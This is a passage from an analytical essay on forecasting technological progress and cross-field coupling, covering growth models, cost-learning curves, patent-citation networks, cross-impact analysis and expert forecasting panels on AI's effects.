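| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Growth falls with the cube of past ideas | Bloom and colleagues, whose findings others dispute |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.3 | Assumed, with support from other studies |
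| Share of tasks that machines can never do | 3% or none | Chosen to show different futures |

Jones and Tonetti themselves call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". It matters a great deal, because the rate at which machines take over tasks largely sets the strength of the loop. They give an approximate formula for it:

Strength ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × yearly automation rate) / 3%

At their estimate of 1.7% a year, the result is just below 1. At 1.5% it is 0.88 and growth eventually settles at a steady rate, while at 2% it is 1.12 and growth explodes. The outcome therefore depends on a difference of half a percentage point in a number that came from a chatbot, though the change would take many decades in either case.

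The evidence for an elasticity of 0.3 is better but indirect. Most studies estimate how easily capital in general replaces labour, with results from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because they also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. This gives an upper limit but does not show that the value is 0.3. If the true value were 0.7, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would multiply output by 2.6 instead of raising it by 19%.

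Their other evidence is that the share of income paid to computers and related equipment in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became far cheaper. If the elasticity were above 1, businesses would have bought so much more computing that its share would have risen. This is good evidence about the computers of the last 25 years, which could do only certain tasks. An AI system that can do most of what a person does at a computer might be much easier to substitute for people.

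The closest figures available for research are the two from software, Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 and Kwa's minimum of 0.5. These imply quite different limits. If AI did half the work infinitely fast, research would go 1.26 times as fast under the lower figure and twice as fast under the higher one. Similar estimates for biology or chemistry would be more useful for judging Amodei's forecast than another run of a growth model.

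We can learn very little from past data about the last row of the table, the share of tasks that machines can never do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this share determines long-run growth, which explodes if machines can eventually do every task and falls to about 0.5% a year if they can never do the last 3%. But when Jones and Tonetti continue the historical pattern, the paths for different shares are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

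## Models fitted to patents, costs and performance records

The growth models depend partly on guesses, and most of their forecasts are for decades from now. Other forecasters fit much simpler equations to long records of prices and patents. They can backtest a method by giving it only the data from before some past date, then comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened.

Most of these methods model one technology at a time, without links between fields, so they are a useful baseline. If a model that includes such links can't forecast more accurately than they do on years that weren't used to fit it, the links don't improve forecasts.

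### Two rules about cost

The first rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt)

The second goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything ever made, doubles:

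cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−ω)

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−ω). For solar panels ω is about 0.38, so each doubling cuts the price by about 23%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later years that they dropped it from the comparison. Adding a term for AI to a forecasting rule could likewise improve its fit to past data while making its forecasts worse. In the backtests, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

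Devendra Sahal had explained the near-tie between Wright's law and Moore's law in 1979. If output grows at a steady rate, so does cumulative output, and a forecast based on years matches one based on doublings of cumulative output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this on 51 technologies. In its solar data, cumulative output grew by 0.318 a year on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by 0.38 gives 0.121, which matches the yearly fall in price on the same scale. The paper's backtest gave Wright's law the true later output, which a real forecaster would not have, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

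The rules do differ in what they imply a government can achieve. A subsidy for solar power speeds up progress if making panels causes the price to fall, but it only buys more panels if the price would fall at the same rate anyway. The records can't show which is true, because cheaper panels also sell better, so falling prices could be causing the higher output.

### How far off a forecast is likely to be

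A forecast with no error range is of little use for planning. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a range for Moore's law by treating cost as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by the average trend plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term covers future shocks, which add up. The second covers the chance that the forecaster got the trend wrong, and it grows faster.

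They tested this on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 forecasts, each made from only six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for these runs, the predicted spread of errors matched the real one well.

Their main example was the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. It had been falling by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15 and 33 past changes in the data. The table shows the results of their corrected formula in 2013 dollars.

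| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range | Chance of no fall since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13–1.27 | 11% |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05–1.23 | 7% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | 5% |

By 2025 Chinese factories were selling solar panels for around 10 cents a watt, well below the middle forecast but inside the forecast range. Without the correction for runs, the estimated chance that prices would not fall by 2030 would be about 1%, which would be too confident.

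The ranges apply only to technologies that improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known to exclude nuclear electricity, whose costs went on to rise two- or threefold. The true error for a new technology is therefore larger than the formula gives, because nobody knows yet whether its costs will fall.

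The evidence is also mixed on whether such forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts more than about eleven years ahead predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of these methods, describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which both the experts and the two cost rules predicted slower cost declines than occurred.

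A rule that works for one component can also fail for the whole system. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Panels became cheaper than the trend suggested, yet unsubsidised American rooftop systems still produced electricity at roughly 15 cents or more. Much of that cost is for installation, wiring and sales, which fell more slowly than the price of panels.

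The fastest-improving technologies are the hardest to forecast, because yearly shocks are larger when improvement is faster. DNA sequencing is the extreme case, with a trend of 0.84 a year and shocks of 0.83. Even without the correction for runs, a ten-year forecast from 13 years of such data has a 95% range from a 4-fold to a nearly 5-million-fold fall in price. That range correctly reflects the uncertainty of forecasting from a short, volatile record, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

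### Improvement rates from patents

Good cost records exist for only a few dozen technologies, while patents cover nearly all technologies. But the number of patents in a field does not predict how fast the technology improves. Benson, a researcher at MIT, told MIT News that 3D printing had 300 to 500 patents and was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000.

Where a field's patents sit in the network of citations works much better. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used it in four steps:

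1. They sorted the US patent system into 1,757 technology domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. To find the patents that best represent a domain, they looked for overlap between the US and international classification systems.
2. They measured how central the patents linked to each domain are. A patent is central if many chains of citations, from old inventions to new ones, run through it.
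3. They used an equation that related centrality to the yearly improvement of 30 technologies whose performance researchers had already measured.
4. They applied the equation to all the domains.

Most domains improve slowly, with more than 80% of the estimated rates below 25% a year. The fastest-improving domains are mostly in software and networks.

The equation comes from *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020), which compared many patent measures by repeatedly fitting each to some technologies and testing it on the others. Centrality predicted improvement rates best, accounting for 64% of their variation. Its errors were about 60% as large as those from giving every technology the average rate. But only 30 technologies had measured improvement rates, so the estimate for any one of the other 1,700 or so could be far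 off.

One plausible reason centrality works is that a field built on widely used ideas benefits whenever other people improve those ideas. If so, the estimate already includes some of the coupling between fields. But the method gives each domain a single rate. If machine learning began advancing twice as fast next year, the forecast for drug design would not change until new patents had shifted the citation network. The method therefore cannot predict how faster progress in one field would affect another, which a convergence forecast needs to do.

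### Models with links between fields

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, put the links in directly. They took 1.8 million US patents and measured, from citations up to 1994, how often patents in one field cite those in another at each age from one to ten years. Then they predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using recent patenting in the fields it cites:

expected patents in field A = sum over other fields and ages of (A's citation rate to that field at that age × patents the field filed that many years ago)

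Suppose that, in the past, medical-device patents made 20 citations for every 1,000 computing patents that were seven years old. Then 3,000 computing patents from 1990 add 60 to the forecast for medical devices in 1997.

Their example compares nuclear and X-ray technology with chemical coatings, two fields that patented at similar rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray patents drew heavily on electrical measuring, while coatings patents drew on miscellaneous chemicals. From 1985 to 1994, patenting grew much less in electrical measuring than in miscellaneous chemicals. After 1995, it grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

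The predictions explained 55% of the variation in patenting across fields, but much of that is because large fields stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's usual size and the ups and downs common to all fields, the predictions explained 14%. In that stricter test, a field with 10% more expected patents than usual had about 8.5% more actual ones. With 353 narrower classes instead of 36 broad fields, the increase was only 3–4%.

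This is evidence of coupling, but not a ten-year forecast. The prediction for 2004 uses patents filed in other fields up to 2003, so a forecaster in 1994 could not have made it. The results held after removing any single field, but not after removing all the computing and communications fields. For the 1990s, then, the finding is partly about the spread of computing, the area where forecasts from the 1960s onward did best.

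Pichler and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. The steady state of their model, which earlier showed two linked technologies growing at more similar rates, is

growth of A = (A's own effort + β × weighted growth of the other fields A cites) / (1 − β × A's share of citations to itself)

The weights are the shares of A's citations that go to each field, and β measures how much growth depends on existing knowledge. For example, a field with 60% of its citations to itself, a β of 0.9 and an own-effort term of 0.5 percentage points grows by 5% a year if the other fields it cites also grow by 5%. If they speed up to 10%, it grows by 8.9%.

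They fitted this to US patents in about 650 fields, using citations from 1947 onward and no data after 2002. They then forecast each field's patents for every year from 2003 to 2017, once using the true later growth of neighbouring fields and once using only information available in 2002. The baseline was a standard time-series model that extends each field's own past and ignores other fields.

| Result against the uncoupled baseline | Neighbours' later growth supplied | Data up to 2002 only |
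|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields with a smaller average error | 86% | 63% |
| Fields significantly better | 69% | 41% |
| Fields significantly worse | 6% | 18% |

The right-hand column is the one that matters to a forecaster, and it is less impressive than the 20% in the paper's abstract. The gain is the baseline's percentage error minus the coupled model's. If the baseline is wrong by 70% and the coupled model by 50%, the gain is 20 percentage points, less than a third of the baseline's error. Averages of percentage errors also favour low forecasts, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. Pichler and colleagues avoided such averages for this reason when they tuned their models, but used them for the headline gains.

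The choice of test years adds to this problem. After strong growth in the 1990s, the US patent office granted about 167,000 ordinary patents in 2002 and almost as many in 2009. A model that extended the 1990s trend would have overshot in nearly every field, so any model with lower forecasts would have looked good. When the model was given the neighbouring fields' true growth, the gain peaked at about 63 points in 2009, but those growth figures would have revealed the stagnation whatever its cause. Repeating the test from many different starting years would show how much of the gain remains. Until that is done, the safer figure is the 63% of fields with smaller errors, which supports a modest benefit from the links.

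### Later work with text and machine learning

Citations are a limited record of who learned from whom, so some researchers now compare the text of patents as well. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) compared the wording of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021. They found that a burst of invention in neighbouring fields affected a sector fairly quickly. Stronger links to other sectors took longer to have an effect, but that effect lasted longer, and over the long run the two mattered about equally. If this holds for AI, early measurements will mostly pick up the quick effect.

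Machine learning can also predict which topics researchers will combine. In 2023 Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from 143,000 AI papers and ran a contest to predict which pairs would first appear together in later papers. Given one pair that later appeared together and one that did not, the best entries ranked the first higher more than nine times in ten. Surprisingly, the winners relied on hand-picked features of the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, rather than on a neural network that learned its own features.

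That score makes the model look more useful than it is for choosing what to fund. Suppose 100 of 100,000 possible pairs of topics will join. A model that finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the pairs that won't join would list about 5,055 pairs, and only about 1% of them would be right. Even a correct prediction only means that the two topics will overlap, not that either will advance faster.

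### Coupling or a common cause?

Two fields can grow together because one helps the other, or because an outside factor drives growth in both. If a government doubles its medical research budget, patents on drugs and on diagnostic tests will rise together. Those patents also cite each other, so a model with citation links will attribute the budget's effect to coupling between the fields.

Both research groups checked whether a shared push could explain their results. Pichler and colleagues reshuffled the links between fields 1,000 times, and the correlation between a field's growth and its neighbours' disappeared. That rules out a push that affects all fields equally, but not one that affects a cluster of related fields. Acemoglu and colleagues used the direction of citations. Under a shared push, the fields that cite field A should predict A's growth as well as the fields A cites, but most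 of the predictive power came from the fields A cites. This is the better test, though a budget that reaches basic fields a few years before applied ones would produce the same result.

The size of β is another reason for caution. Pichler and colleagues estimated it at 0.85 from one-year growth and 0.94 from ten-year growth. In their model, if every field raised its own effort term by one point, growth in every field would rise by 1/(1 − β) points, which is about 7 points at 0.85 and 17 at 0.94. Effects that large are hard to believe, and a common cause of growth across fields would push the estimates of β upward, so they are best read as upper estimates of coupling.

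Patents also measure activity, which is only loosely linked to progress, as 3D printing shows. Pichler and colleagues left how patenting turns into lower costs for later work. AI could loosen the link further if it makes patents easier to write, much as it has increased lines of code far more than finished software.

Patent records also lag behind invention. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, the patent office took five years to finish reviewing 98% of applications. At that pace, records downloaded at the end of 2026 would be nearly complete only for inventions filed up to 2021, before most laboratories used chatbots.

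The biggest problem with applying these models to AI is that they assume fairly stable links between technologies. This was reasonable in the past, since the citation shares Acemoglu and colleagues measured in one decade had a correlation above 0.9 with those in the next. But a network based on links from 2017 would show almost no connection between protein research and machine learning, and AlphaFold would have made its forecast wrong within a few years. Patent citations may not show the new link even afterwards, since a chemist who uses an AI model has no reason to cite a patent on neural networks.

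### A backtest for AI

The same approach could test whether AI is speeding up other fields. It needs two models that differ in a single term:

growth of a field = own trend + effect of neighbouring fields + γ × (exposure to AI) × (growth of AI)

In the model without AI, γ is zero. Exposure is how much a field stands to gain from AI. To limit hindsight bias, the researchers would have to set its value using data from before the test begins. They could measure it by the share of the field's papers that already used machine learning, or by how much of the field's work a computer can check.

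The outcomes should be performance records wherever possible, such as the error of a three-day weather forecast or the cost of a battery, supplemented by patents and papers. Researchers would then forecast 2021 to 2026 with both models, using only data through the end of 2020, and compare the two models' errors.

This backtest could fail even if AI has had a large effect. Few fields used AI heavily before 2021, so a γ fitted to the earlier years would be close to zero and the two models would make nearly the same forecasts. In a second test that avoids this problem, researchers estimate γ on half the fields over 2021–2026 and check whether it improves the predictions for the other half. If only the second test succeeded, it would mean that AI speeds up fields in a regular way but that nobody could have forecast this from the earlier record. As a check on both tests, researchers could shuffle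 the exposure scores among fields, as Pichler and colleagues shuffled citations. If the shuffled scores do as well as the real ones, the AI term only reflects growth common to all fields.

For detecting an effect of AI, the number of fields studied matters more than the details of the equation. Farmer and Lafond's results suggest shocks of about 0.10 a year for a technology that improves by 10% a year. With 20 past changes to learn from, the typical error of a five-year forecast is then about 0.33 on the logarithmic scale. If AI raised the rate of improvement from 10% to 15% a year, the extra improvement over five years would be 0.25 on the same scale, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary error in a single technology. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 27 fields exposed to AI and 27 unexposed ones, and more if their errors move together, as when energy prices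 change. If AI doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, about seven of each would be enough.

The databases behind the cost rules are almost exactly the size the test needs, about 54 fields. But most of the technologies in them are industrial chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The test therefore needs new records for current technologies that measure performance in the same unit every year. It would also be worth freezing a second set of forecasts now, for 2027 to 2031, because by the end of 2026 everyone who could design the first test already knows much of its result.

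## Asking experts linked questions

Patent records can't show a link between fields before it forms. Experts sometimes anticipate such links, and since the 1960s forecasters have tried to express that knowledge in numbers.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had run the 1964 RAND study that later scored 16%, devised cross-impact analysis in 1966. It began as a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its hundredth anniversary. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the game's cards, each of which showed a possible event and its probability. A player rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and the back of the card listed how the event changed the chances of others. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a computer to play the game many times.

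### Four numbers for two events

Suppose event A is that AI learns to predict which drugs are toxic, and event B is that fewer drug trials fail. An expert gives A a 40% chance, B a 50% chance, and B an 80% chance if A happens. These three numbers fix a fourth, the chance of B without A. In 100 possible futures, A happens in 40, and B happens in 32 of those. B happens in 50 futures altogether, so the other 18 must be among the 60 without A:

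P(B given not A) = (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.3

The expert's numbers therefore imply that B is 50 percentage points more likely with A than without it. If asked directly, the same expert might give B a 50% chance without A, thinking that things would carry on as before. But the overall chance of B would then be 62%, so at least one of the four numbers has to change.

Some sets of answers contradict themselves. If the expert had given A a 70% chance, A and B would happen together in 56 futures out of 100, but B would happen in only 50. Gordon considers finding such contradictions one of the method's main benefits.

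### Simulating a matrix

For a longer list of events, experts fill in a matrix with one judgement for each ordered pair. A computer then simulates it using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

1. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens.
2. It adjusts the odds of the other events. If A happens, B's odds go from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 80%. If A doesn't happen, they fall to 0.43, or 30%.
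3. It continues until it has settled every event, then starts again.
4. After many runs, the share in which an event happened is its new probability.

Researchers can then set one event's probability to 100% and see what changes. Gordon did this in an example about the chemical industry. One event, that computers would do much of chemical research by 2000, had a 25% chance. Another, that conventional research would bring declining returns, had a 20% chance, or 5% if computers did much of the research. But when Gordon made the computer event certain, the chance of declining returns in the simulation was 13%.

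The random order explains the gap. In about half the runs, the program settles whether returns decline before it gets to computers, so computers have no effect on the result. Averaging 20% and 5% would give 12.5%. The other results in Gordon's tests also fall about halfway, so this version of the method roughly halves every effect that the experts enter. Settling causes before their effects would avoid the problem.

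The number of judgements is harder to deal with. Ten events need 90 judgements and 40 need 1,560, which would take 26 hours at one minute each. Gordon warns that people are likely to fall asleep before they finish. Dividing the questions among more people leaves few answers to each. In Metaculus and FLI's *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, a workshop of about 20 people produced an average of only five or six forecasts per question.

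Asking experts only about pairs of events also misses effects that need three or more. Better drug design, robotic laboratories and faster trials might achieve little alone but a great deal together, which is the kind of effect that convergence forecasters usually promise. Covering every group of three would take more questions, because ten events form 45 pairs but 120 such groups.

### Correlation taken for cause

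In the drug example, A happens in 32 of the 50 futures with B, so learning that B has happened raises the chance of A from 40% to 64%, even if B has no influence on A. Whenever one event makes another more likely, the second is also evidence for the first. Anyone who reads consistent conditional probabilities as effects will therefore conclude that the two events speed each other up, even when the influence runs only one way.

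A sample matrix in Gordon's paper shows how easy it is to confuse conditional probabilities with estimates of effects. Event 1 has a 25% chance and event 2 has a 40% chance. Event 2 rises to 50% if event 1 happens, which puts the chance of both at 12.5%. Event 1 rises to 60% if event 2 happens, which puts the chance of both at 24%. Each judgement passes Gordon's consistency test, but they can't both be ordinary conditional probabilities. They could both be estimates of effects, but then the consistency test would not apply. Researchers need to ask experts either what they would expect if they learned that an event had happened, or what they would expect if somebody made it happen.

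Common causes are a problem here, as they are with patent data. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an investment boom. AI and drug research each have a 60% chance of a breakthrough in a boom and a 20% chance without a boom. Neither field affects the other. Drug research still has a 50% chance of a breakthrough if AI has one, but only 33% if AI doesn't. Asking separately about futures with and without a boom would make the gap disappear.

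### The current panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, runs the largest continuing effort to collect dated forecasts about AI from experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this monthly survey, called LEAP, of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

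The second survey, in August and September 2025, covered science and medicine. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part, and their median forecasts were:

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
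| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that involve AI | – | about 30% | – |

These are dated, checkable forecasts about AI's spread into other fields, but they don't measure coupling. AI-discovered drugs could reach 25% of sales by replacing other new drugs, without increasing the total number of new drugs. The measure of papers may also become less reliable because it relies on abstracts. Some panellists pointed out that scientists may stop mentioning AI there once everyone uses it, as they stopped mentioning computers.

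A related survey did ask linked questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and several hundred members of the public three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave it a 14% chance, with these median forecasts:

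| Growth per year | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Productivity, five years to 2030 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Productivity, five years to 2050 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Productivity here means output beyond what more labour and capital explain. Karger and colleagues checked that the answers were consistent, much as Gordon recommended, and asked people to revise inconsistent ones. If we treat the medians as averages, which is only approximately right, the first row implies growth of about 2.4% without rapid progress. The possibility of rapid progress therefore adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the economists' overall forecast, because they think rapid progress is unlikely.

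The survey also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different effects from the same AI, and much less because they expected AI itself to develop differently. For example, under the rapid scenario, AI specialists forecast growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while economists forecast 3.5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about coupling, on which there is the least evidence.

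Karger and colleagues add that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap between them doesn't measure AI's effect alone.

### How well such forecasters have done

Scores exist for an earlier project, a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. On AI, the forecasters gave low probabilities to what actually happened:

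| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Someone forecasting AI's effect on energy could therefore be too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about the energy technology. These errors might cancel out in a single overall forecast, but a linked question would reveal both.

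Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. A panel's linked forecasts therefore need a trend as a baseline, as the patent models do.

The newer panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its experts gave a 10% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved with AI by 2027. Less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Some panellists who gave low forecasts had relied on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award.

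In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast as 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### A convergence study without linked questions

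The US Army has used a looser method. In *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035*, Delcour, Duncan and colleagues (2020) asked how eight fields, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, would converge in ways that mattered to the Army. The team, four military officers and a diplomat who described themselves as non-experts, had 24 weeks. They listed 31 likely innovations and chose six convergences using group discussion, network analysis and intuition.

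Their network described one-way coupling between fields. Robotics, AI and autonomous systems gained most from other fields, while nanotechnology and neurotechnology helped the others and gained little. However, the key findings don't estimate how likely each convergence would be if one of its fields stalled.

They describe outcomes as "likely" or "highly likely" even where many things have to go right. One "highly likely" outcome needs innovations in five fields. If each had an 85% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 44%, so the conclusion requires either near-certainty about every field or strong links between them. The team also gave the number of possible outcomes as 1.7 × 10⁴⁶, which is 31³¹. If each of the 31 innovations either happens or doesn't, there are 2³¹ outcomes, or about 2 billion.

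One finding was that large cities in advanced countries would probably use AI and 5G to integrate their operations by 2025. That date has passed, but nobody can score the forecast without a way to measure integration.

### Writing a useful linked question

A useful linked question names a measurable cause and a measurable effect in another field, gives a date for each, and asks how likely the effect is both with and without the cause. The cause should also be uncertain, because otherwise learning whether it happened will, on average, barely change the forecast for the effect. In the drug example, finding out whether A happens changes the forecast for B by an average of 24 percentage points (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20). If A had only a 1% chance and still raised B to 80%, the average change would be 0.6 points.

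In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ranked questions about the risk of human extinction from AI by their value of information, a measure of this kind. They interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions. The questions that would be resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. But the ratings came from only eight forecasters, and the process took a lot of work.

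The three questions below follow these rules:

| Field | Cause | Effect | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | In the 2027 and 2028 Atlantic hurricane seasons, an AI model's three-day track errors are at least 20% smaller than those of the best physics-based model | In 2029 and 2030, the official three-day track error is at least 25% below its 2020–2024 average | Yearly verification reports of the US National Hurricane Center |
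| Medicine | By the end of 2028, at least half of the AI-discovered drugs that finish phase two trials enter phase three | The FDA's main drug centre approves an average of at least 60 novel drugs a year in 2031–2033 | ClinicalTrials.gov and the FDA's yearly list |
| Chips | By the end of 2027, METR measures an 80% time horizon of at least 100 hours | At the end of 2030, the most efficient AI chip does at least 1.5 times as many operations per joule as the 2016–2026 trend predicts | METR's published results and Epoch AI's records of AI chips |

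Each forecaster would estimate the chance of the cause, the chance of the effect with and without the cause, and the overall chance of the effect. The overall chance must agree with the other three estimates.

The weather question should have the clearest answer, because forecasters can adopt a better model within a season. The medicine question tests whether a gain in one stage of drug development reaches the final output. The FDA averaged about 47 approvals a year from 2016 to 2025. The chip question matters most for mutual acceleration, because AI already benefits greatly from chips but the measured benefit of AI to chips is small.

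Before the medicine question opens, its writers should publish a list of which drugs count as AI-discovered. Mantic's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* has useful rules of this kind, such as not counting a new use of a drug that the FDA has already approved. Growth in drug research spending could be a common cause of the linked outcomes, so the writers should also ask for separate answers for high and low growth. The chip question needs a rule for cancelling it if METR stops publishing the measure, which is a real possibility as AI becomes too capable for the tests.

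### Panels with a stake, and the branch that never happens

The 26 NBIC panellists had all contributed to the project whose promises they were putting dates on. Modern panels have weaker versions of this problem. LEAP includes people who work at AI companies, although Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between forecasts from different types of expert. Self-selection may matter more, since 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited to take the economic survey completed it.

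In early 2026, LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would forecast better than they do. Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report was much more nuanced than the institute's summary. Good Judgment may have been right, but it sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a commercial interest in the answer.

One remedy is to have people who disagree choose the questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people in two camps, one of which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

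People with a stake can also exploit a weakness in scoring. If A happens, judges can score the forecast for B given A, but nobody learns what would have happened without A. A promoter can claim that B has a 90% chance with a new programme (A) and a 10% chance without it. Once the government funds the programme, no result can show that the 10% was wrong.

Requiring an overall forecast for B limits this, because judges can score that forecast whatever happens, and combined with the other forecasts it determines the one for the branch that didn't happen. But this only tests whether the forecaster is consistent. A better approach is to ask the same question about many separate cases. Some national weather services will adopt AI models by 2028 and others won't, so both branches will happen somewhere. The services that adopt early may be richer or better run, so judges should compare each service's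 change in accuracy with its own earlier trend.

A randomised trial removes that difficulty, because chance decides who gets the AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the result of a trial that tested whether language models improve people's skill at biology lab work. Such a trial shows what happens both with and without AI, so judges can score the predicted effect itself. This works for a single task over a limited period, but nobody can randomly assign AI to a whole field of science.
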